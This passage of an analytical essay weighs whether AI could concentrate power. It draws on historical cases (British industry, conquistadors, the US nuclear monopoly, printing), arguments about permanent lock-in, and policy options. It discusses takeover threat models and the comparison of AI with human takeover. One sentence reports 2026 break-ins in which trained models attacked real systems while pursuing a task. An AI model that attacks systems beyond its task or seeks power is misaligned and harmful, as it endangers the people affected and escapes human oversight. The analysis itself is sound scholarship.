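Among these dates, Britain's share was highest in 1880, at 23%. It then fell as other countries gained on Britain, although British factories were producing more than ever. According to Bairoch's figures in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, manufacturing per head grew between 1860 and 1913 by a factor of 1.8 in Britain, 5.7 in Germany and 6 in the United States. By 1913 the United States had overtaken Britain on this measure, and Germany had reached about three quarters of the British level.

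Britain helped its competitors to catch up. Allen mentions that millions of Britons moved to North America and Australasia, and that British savers found many more opportunities to invest abroad. The competitors also developed their own methods. Acemoglu and Johnson describe how American manufacturers standardised parts and processes so that less skilled workers could produce more, a method that later spread to Britain.

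But the lead did compound against countries that didn't industrialise. Britain's manufacturing per head was about 1.4 times India's in 1750 and nearly 60 times India's by 1913. Britain ruled India for much of that time, so Indians could not choose their own trade policy. Bénétrix and his co-authors found that less industrialised countries as a group caught up only between 1920 and 1990, and fastest after 1950. So even a lead that ends once others copy it can last for several generations.

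In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains why inventing a technology first may not be enough for a country to rise. According to Wellisz's *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), Ding argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses in most industries, throughout their economies, rather than by dominating a few leading industries. Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding's explanation, as summarized in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, is that it didn't because the United States had more software engineers and computer scientists, which allowed American firms to use computers more widely.

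If Ding is right, a country whose hospitals and factories make good use of slightly older AI may gain more than a country that has the best model but uses it in only a few places. But his theory is about economic growth over decades, so it doesn't rule out a quick military advantage.

It also assumes that people with the right skills are scarce. An AI system that could do an engineer's work would supply the skills along with the technology. Followers could catch up much faster if they could buy such a system, but they might fall further behind than Germany ever did if its owner kept it for itself. Cotton mills also couldn't design better mills, so Britain's lead lacked the feedback that people fear in AI research, where AI systems could design better AI systems.

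### Could a few hundred men conquer an empire?

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses three cases from the early sixteenth century to argue that a group could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire after arriving with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo thinks that advantages in technology and strategy, none of them enormous, probably explain these victories.

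The odds against the Spaniards look less extraordinary when their local allies are included. Kokotajlo puts Cortés's force for the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521 at about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his army. The city of Tlaxcala, which sheltered him, had already been thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs. Smallpox had also killed people on all sides and thrown the Aztec command into confusion. Pizarro likewise reached an empire that disease and civil war had weakened. Historians therefore stress disease and local allies as well as guns and steel.

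Kokotajlo replies that disease can't explain Albuquerque's success, because it didn't help Europeans in Asia as it did in the Americas. This is a good answer about Albuquerque. But he mostly took trading ports, which is much easier than ruling the people inland, so his case doesn't show what Cortés would have achieved without smallpox.

Another problem is that people mainly remember the expeditions that won. If 40 small expeditions set out and each had a 5% chance of conquering an empire, about two would succeed and become famous. In 1528, around 300 men under Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida, and only four members of the expedition eventually reached Mexico City. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian, but in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read some history books and that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

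The conquests show that a group can take power without being stronger than everyone else combined. Cortés needed only to be useful to people who hated the Aztecs more than they feared him. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties and ruled their allies too. A company that supplied AI to several rival governments might gain a similar position, since each government could worry more about the others than about its supplier.

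The conquests by Cortés and Pizarro differ from the case of an AI company in important ways. The Aztecs had no experience of Spanish conquest on the mainland, whereas an AI company works under a government that can watch and restrain it. Cortés and Pizarro also came to conquer, so their success is evidence about what a small group can do if it wants to, but not about whether power can concentrate without anyone intending it.

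### Why the United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It didn't use them to rule the Soviet Union, or even to stop it from building a bomb. This might seem like good evidence that a democracy with a decisive advantage won't exploit it.

America's early advantage in atomic weapons was much smaller than it looked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes a plan to devastate 20 Soviet cities with 196 atomic bombs, at a time when the United States had nine. The planners did not reliably know how many bombs their own country had. They expected to lose up to 35% of the bombers. At that rate, only about six of the nine bombs would have reached their targets.

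More bombs would not have solved the problem at once, because the number the military thought it needed to win also rose. Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII* cites a 1945 study that called for at least 39 bombs and a 1949 plan that called for 292. The B-36, a bomber that could reach almost any target in the world, wasn't fully operational until 1951. Before then, the Soviet army might have responded to an attack by overrunning much of western Europe.

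Some people wanted to act before the American nuclear monopoly ended. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, suggested in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive include early official thinking about preventive war.

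George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly* helps explain why nobody carried out such a threat. According to a passage relayed in an online discussion, *USA Declares Nuclear Monopoly After WWII*, the people who most feared the Soviet Union were also the most reluctant to threaten it before the United States had more bombs. They thought Stalin might accept the loss of a few cities and rely on his larger army. While they waited for a bigger arsenal, the Soviet Union built its own bomb.

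Officials had moral objections too. NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper, rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because it probably wouldn't force Moscow to surrender. It is hard to tell how much each reason contributed.

The United States conditionally offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for international control between July 1944 and June 1946. Under one of them, the American Baruch Plan, the United States would have surrendered its bombs once an international authority controlled the technology everywhere. The Soviet Gromyko Plan would have banned the weapons first. The American offer was evidence of restraint, but it would have left the United States ahead until everyone else had submitted to inspection, and the two sides never agreed.

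The case therefore only modestly supports the hope that whoever gains a decisive advantage will hold back. Restraint is easier when an attack would probably fail, and the United States had used the bomb on two Japanese cities when it expected this to help end a war. A country with a large lead in AI might not face the same delay, at least in cyberwarfare, because it can copy software in minutes. It might also be able to disable a rival's weapons without killing anyone, which would weaken the moral objection to attacking as well as the practical one.

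### Who gained from the printing press?

Some technologies have spread power, and printing is a standard example. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. According to Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the price of books fell by two thirds over the next half-century, and by 1500 printers had set up presses in about 200 of the more than 1,000 European cities in the paper's records.

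Dittmar found that cities with a printing press by 1500 grew 60% faster over the following century than otherwise similar cities without one. Printers might have chosen cities with good prospects, so he also compared cities by their distance from Mainz, where only a few men knew how printing worked at first. The technology spread outwards as printers set up shop elsewhere, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early, whatever their prospects. Dittmar still found a large effect with this method.

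Part of the reason was commercial. Hundreds of printed manuals taught merchants to calculate interest, convert currencies and keep accounts, and port cities, which traded most, gained most from having a press. Cheap books also helped some poor people rise. Thomas Platter wandered across Europe without money, began school at 18, and taught himself Hebrew and Greek while working as a rope maker. He became a wealthy schoolmaster and printer.

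Dittmar measured population, not who governed, and cities can grow without power being shared more widely. Still, the printed books went mainly to merchants, lawyers, teachers and craftsmen, so printing plausibly strengthened the urban middle class relative to nobles and priests.

Churches and states also used the press. Gutenberg's generation printed indulgences among its first works. These were certificates that the Catholic Church sold to reduce the punishment for sins. Martin Luther's supporters later used the press to attack the practice. In 1557 the English crown gave a single London company control over nearly all printing, partly to suppress books it disliked, and two years later Rome published a list of forbidden books.

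Controls on printing were hard to enforce across Europe because there were so many printers. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* presents data on more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities between 1454 and 1600. When a firm's owner-manager died early, new firms entered the local market and competition increased for years. The technology also spread despite its makers' efforts to keep it secret. The first known published account of how to cast movable type appeared only in 1540, but by then printers had been carrying the knowledge from city to city for almost a century.

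Ordinary people can afford chatbots and learn from them, as they could with cheap books. But a sixteenth-century printer owned his press and decided what to print on it, whereas most people who use AI rent access to a model that a few companies train and can alter. Open-weight models are more like the printing press, although their users still depend on someone else to train the next model. Printing also made people who could read and calculate more valuable. AI can teach those skills too, but it may do the work that people learn them for.

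### The five cases side by side

| Case | Premise tested | Result | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution in Britain | Gains in productivity reach workers without anyone arranging it | Wages probably lagged for decades before they caught up, and handloom weavers never recovered | Employers still needed workers |
| Industrialisation across countries | An early lead compounds | Germany and the United States caught up within decades, but China and India fell further behind | Factories couldn't design better factories |
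| Iberian conquests | A small group can win with modest advantages | It can, but Cortés and Pizarro also had help from local people and disease | Governments can watch and restrain AI companies |
| American nuclear monopoly | Whoever has decisive force uses it | The United States held back, but its force wasn't yet decisive | Software is quick to copy, and an attack might kill nobody |
| Printing press | A new technology can spread power | It probably did, although churches and states also used it | A few companies train the best models |

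## Whether concentrated power would last and how much harm it would do

America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and Britain's industrial lead lasted a few decades. Regimes intended to last forever have also ended, including Hitler's Reich, which was supposed to last a thousand years and fell after 12. Anyone who expects AI to concentrate power permanently has to explain why what ended earlier concentrations of power wouldn't end this one too.

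In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the fullest attempt to answer this question, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By lock-in they mean an event that largely settles some important feature of the long-run future that was quite uncertain before. William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that change needn't become impossible, because rulers might be able to change their society and never do it.

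### Seven ways to lose power

Concentrated rule has ended or changed direction for seven main reasons: a leader died, successors fought, officials or soldiers changed sides, the people revolted, foreign rivals intervened, the economy failed, or people's beliefs changed.

AI might lead to medicine that stops ageing, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, suggests that this alone would extend the average dictator's rule by only about four years, presumably because something else usually ends it first. Succession may matter more. Bryan Caplan, whom they also cite, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. A ruler could avoid this problem by leaving power to an AI that thinks as he did. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI in the 1950s to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the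 police and the army with copies. But each copy might want to be in charge. Finnveden and colleagues warn of such conflict between copies of a human mind, and they expect purpose-built AI systems to be more dependable heirs.

A very small number of officials and soldiers can bring down a government by changing sides. According to 80,000 Hours, only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such coups succeed when everyone else stands aside, but if a regime's soldiers and clerks were aligned AI systems, few people would be left to stand aside. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that such a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies.

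Revolt would be hard without defectors, and harder under constant observation. Finnveden and colleagues consider a regime that assigns every person a full-time AI watcher. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, over six times what the world produces. But the price of computation has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold each decade. If it fell a hundredfold and the economy grew tenfold, the same surveillance would cost about 0.6% of output. A regime might need less surveillance if it only had to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, organising a rival power or escaping into space.

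Foreign rivals can undermine a regime by invading it or by being better off. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no such rivals, and it could survive a stagnant economy because no other country would overtake it. If several powers remained, they might make their division of the world permanent by treaty, provided each could verify that the others' military AI would enforce the terms.

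Changing beliefs are probably the hardest cause to remove, because they affect rulers as well as subjects. People have always had to reinterpret old texts for new situations, which changes what the texts mean. With AGI, a regime could preserve the interpreter along with the text, which MacAskill compares to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the American constitution. He also expects most new minds to be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses. A dictator could fill his country with AI systems that sincerely admire him, so he wouldn't need to spy on them. A very anxious regime could also forbid any philosophy that might change its AI systems' minds.

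### What could still bring a regime down

Finnveden and colleagues claim that, under three assumptions, one institution could rule for a very long time. The assumptions are that AI can do every job at least as well and as cheaply as any person, that engineers can make AI of roughly human ability reliably pursue a goal, and that the institution already dominates the world's armies and economy and wants to keep doing so. They say little about how likely such long rule is.

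Lasting that long takes extraordinary reliability. If a regime has the same chance *p* of falling every year, its chance of lasting *t* years is:

(1 − p)ᵗ

A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need to get that yearly chance below about one in 1.4 million.

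Finnveden and colleagues rely on redundancy to make errors this rare. Suppose an AI judge misreads the regime's founding principles in 1% of hard cases. If three judges decide independently and the majority wins, the error rate falls to 0.03%, and with five judges to 0.001%. The regime could also keep copies of everything it needs on several continents, so that no local disaster could destroy them all.

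But voting helps only if the judges err independently. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so a hundred of them could all make the same mistake. Finnveden and colleagues propose telling each copy the facts in a different order, which would catch some of these errors. They admit they can't rule out every source of drift, since a system that keeps learning about the world may come to understand its goals differently. They are also unsure about cybersecurity, because a single attack might do more damage to a world with one centre of power than to a world with many.

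The ruling group could also split before it had made its power permanent. If ten people seize a country together, they still have to agree on whom the AI obeys, and each has reason to fear the other nine.

A broader objection is that civilisation has always been in flux and will probably stay that way. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is wildly unpredictable too, until the ball settles. The comparison shows that flux can end, but the ball settles because friction slows it down, so the question is whether AI would slow changes in civilisation in a similar way. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as a weak point of his own case in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

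*AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail, but it is still an argument about machines nobody has built. It expresses the most confidence in stability for millions of years on Earth, partly because a regime could achieve that by giving up all progress. I am wary of any confident claim about so long a period.

A regime could be worrying without lasting nearly that long. One that lasted 200 years, for example, would outlive everyone who remembered living under anything else. A regime could first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to secure its rule for the next few centuries.

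### Rulers, values and shares of wealth

"Permanent" rule can mean that the same people stay in charge, that the same values prevail, or that the same unequal distribution of wealth continues. If Ines rules a small country, owns 60% of its machines and has banned Sunday work for religious reasons, her rule could be permanent in the sense that she stays in power, that her religious values prevail, or that ownership of the machines stays just as unequal.

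| What happens | Does Ines stay in charge? | Does the ban last? | Does the 60% share last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine keeps Ines alive for 300 years, but she loses her faith, repeals the ban and gives her machines away | Yes | No | No |
| Ines dies and parliament shares out her machines, but the AI courts she set up still enforce the ban | No | Yes | No |
| A new government repeals the ban but respects property, so her heirs keep the machines | No | No | Yes |

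Fixed terms of office would prevent the first outcome, a way to amend the law would prevent the second, and a tax on inheritance could prevent the third. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than whether a particular person or regime survives. That is plausible over thousands of years, though people living under Ines might reasonably care more about how long that rule lasts.

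Unequal shares also depend on rules, though they may seem the most likely of the three to last naturally. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, people can trade their claims to distant galaxies for assets on Earth, and the wealthy end up in control. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that making these claims tradable is "a design choice".

Some lock-in might be welcome. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights as something people might want to secure for a very long time. They also suggest an institution that resists all changes except those made in a few ways that people endorse, such as by democratic vote.

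### The case for grave harm

The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, an example 80,000 Hours gives of what a small group with unchecked power can do. The killing ended when Vietnam invaded. A world government would have no neighbour to invade it, and the victims of a regime with an automated army would have even less chance than the Cambodians did of stopping the killing themselves.

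Rulers who mean well also make mistakes, and somebody has to be able to correct those mistakes. If the Romans had been able to make their moral views permanent, slavery would still be legal. When power is spread out, some people are likely to question the prevailing view, and others can see how their experiments turn out.

People who seize power also tend to be more ruthless than average. If one person in a hundred is ruthless, and ruthless people are 50 times as likely as others to seize power when they get the chance, then about a third of those who seize it will be ruthless. This argument is weaker when nobody seizes power, for example when the head of a company finds that all her rivals have fallen behind. She may be no worse than average, but once her position is secure, her conscience is her only reason to look after people whose interests have become inconvenient.

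### Could a few people govern tolerably?

The optimistic case is that a very rich ruler who cared even slightly about other people could make them all comfortable by giving away a small share of his wealth, which would take a single instruction to his AI. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* considers what would happen if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad. Their wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow roughly 65,000-fold, before that 1% could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. At one doubling a year, that would take only 16 years.

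*You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents an extreme, cheerful version of this reasoning. It argues that because Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, the worst that could happen to readers under rule by oligarchs is owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies.

Secure rulers might also be less brutal. Autocrats censor and torture partly to stay in power, and 80,000 Hours points out that a ruler nobody could remove would no longer have that motive. He might still act out of spite or fanaticism. Someone might also take power reluctantly, to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI.

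These arguments show that a few people could afford to govern well, but not that they would. A ruler who pledged 10% would keep the pledge only if he wanted to, and he could attach conditions to his gifts, such as silence. The optimistic case is strongest on material comfort, which requires only a little goodwill, and much weaker on freedom, which requires the ruler to tolerate people who disagree with him.

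### Would rule by AI be worse?

Making AI obedient reduces the risk that AI takes over, but can make it easier for a person to take over. The value of alignment therefore depends partly on which takeover would be worse. Tom Davidson leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note.

He expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person does, because evolution often rewarded people for selfishness when they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for behaving well and can watch them much more closely.

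But the average AI system may not be the kind that takes over. Suppose agents have moral scores, and only those below −20 would seize power. Human scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 10. AI scores average 20, but with a standard deviation of 40, because nobody knows what values future systems will have. If both follow a bell curve, the humans who would seize power average about −24 and the AI systems that would do so average about −41, even though AI systems score higher overall.

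Davidson thinks this picture is too pessimistic about AI. Whether an agent seizes power depends less on its ultimate goals than on whether it respects the law and cooperates with others, so developers might give an AI system decent goals but fail to stop it from seizing power. A person who seizes control of the world may well be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson considers less likely in AI. He also expects AI to be more competent and so to avoid some disastrous errors, although a person could avoid them too by following AI advice.

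Several readers disagreed in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One objected that neural networks often learn goals quite different from those their trainers intended, such as identifying rulers in medical images instead of tumours. This reader also argued that an AI takeover would be more likely than a human one to cause human extinction. A human dictator would probably keep some people alive, the reader argued, because most of what people want beyond physical needs involves other people, and things could improve while those people lived. Another reader replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that a dictator with advanced AI might prefer artificial company.

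Davidson himself worries that developers will increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. The 2026 break-ins somewhat support that worry, because models that Anthropic had trained to behave well still attacked real systems while pursuing a task. The risk of extinction is the best reason to consider AI takeover worse than human takeover. If people survived either way, Davidson's comparison would be much closer, and a sadistic human ruler might be the worst outcome.

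### Comfortable people without a say

Suppose the optimists are right and everyone lives well. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of this best case as a richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" Norway. Some philosophers think people in this Norway would still have lost something important, because a political say is valuable in itself. Others value it only as protection against harms such as tyranny. 80,000 Hours notes that, on this second view, people would no longer need a say under a benevolent dictator who could permanently guarantee their welfare.

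An ordinary case suggests that the first view is right. If a rich man decided where his capable sister lived, which doctor she saw and how she spent her days, most people would say that he wronged her, even if he chose well and she was healthier than she would have been otherwise. The second view is also less comforting than it sounds, because nobody could check in advance that a ruler would stay benevolent, or remove him if he changed. Political exclusion therefore harms even people who are well off, though less than hunger or torture would.

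### Restricting AI or spreading it

Measures against concentrated power can increase other dangers. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, describes a trade-off between control and distribution. Fear of terrorists is a reason to restrict access to the best models, while fear of rule by a few is a reason to spread it. The post favours narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. (Its writer, who has ties to OpenAI and Harvard, may have an interest in wide sales.)

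80,000 Hours gives three arguments for having fewer holders of power. A sole developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons, and a world with one dominant country would have no wars between great powers. It replies that regulation and international agreements could also reduce these risks, and that the struggle to become the sole holder might make everyone more reckless. The second reply is particularly important because the benefits of having one holder would come only after that struggle ended.

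How many actors can hold a dangerous model at an acceptable risk depends on how good the defences are. Suppose each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of trying to cause a catastrophe with the model. With three holders, the chance of at least one attempt is about 0.3% a year, and with 1,000 it is about 63%. If defences stop 99 attempts in 100, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 holders succeeds is about 1% a year.

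The Windows on Theory post predicts that AI will help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, since even a small hospital could afford an AI security team. This is a reason to make AI widely available. Its view on biological weapons is more tentative, and it presents restrictions there as a way to gain time for measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Giving more people access to AI can also add checks on power, if they include the people responsible for oversight. According to the post, courts and legislatures have adopted AI more slowly than the executive branch and may be unable to restrain a government that uses AI to act faster. The post proposes giving them AI monitors, which could read far more classified material than human inspectors because operators could erase the monitors' memory afterwards.

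#### Open-weight release

Publishing a model's weights is the most thorough way to spread it. One reader of *Against the permanent underclass* recommends working on open models to "tilt the balance of AI power toward the masses". Nobody can later cut off a newspaper or small country that has downloaded the weights, which protects them against a company or government that controls access. But most people would still have few chips to run the model on.

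Open release also removes a safeguard on which the Windows on Theory post relies, the chance that the company running a model will detect misuse. The post suggests that a North Korean intelligence officer might ask an American model for help with a weapon if the worst that could happen was a refusal, but would hesitate if the company might detect him and expose the plan. With downloaded weights, he could run the model unobserved on his own computers. Open release would not necessarily slow the race either, since it helps followers catch up but may also make the leader hurry.

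The case for open release is therefore good for models whose worst uses society can already defend against, but poor for a model that could help a small group start a pandemic. Delaying the release of such a model until defences are ready would keep much of the benefit, as long as courts, journalists and independent researchers had supervised access in the meantime.

#### One international project

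A single international project that included every serious competitor could stop the race and give its researchers time to test each model. But a plotter would then need to capture only one organisation, and no rival would be strong enough to expose or resist the plot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a global government with no competitors could use AI to enforce its constitution for an extremely long time.

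Even a project that only paused development could entrench whoever was ahead. The Windows on Theory post compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entrenched the countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. Inspectors would also find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, and inspections intrusive enough to reveal the difference could also concentrate power.

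A project could restrict the training of the most powerful models without restricting everything else. The post calls it a pleasant surprise that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal in *AI 2040*, combines controls on development with complete research transparency and wide diffusion of AI. An international project could likewise publish its safety findings, sell access to its tested models and spread its chips among member countries, so that no single government could seize them all. Its founders would still have to decide who could change its rules, and they would be wise to let its powers expire unless members voted to renew them.
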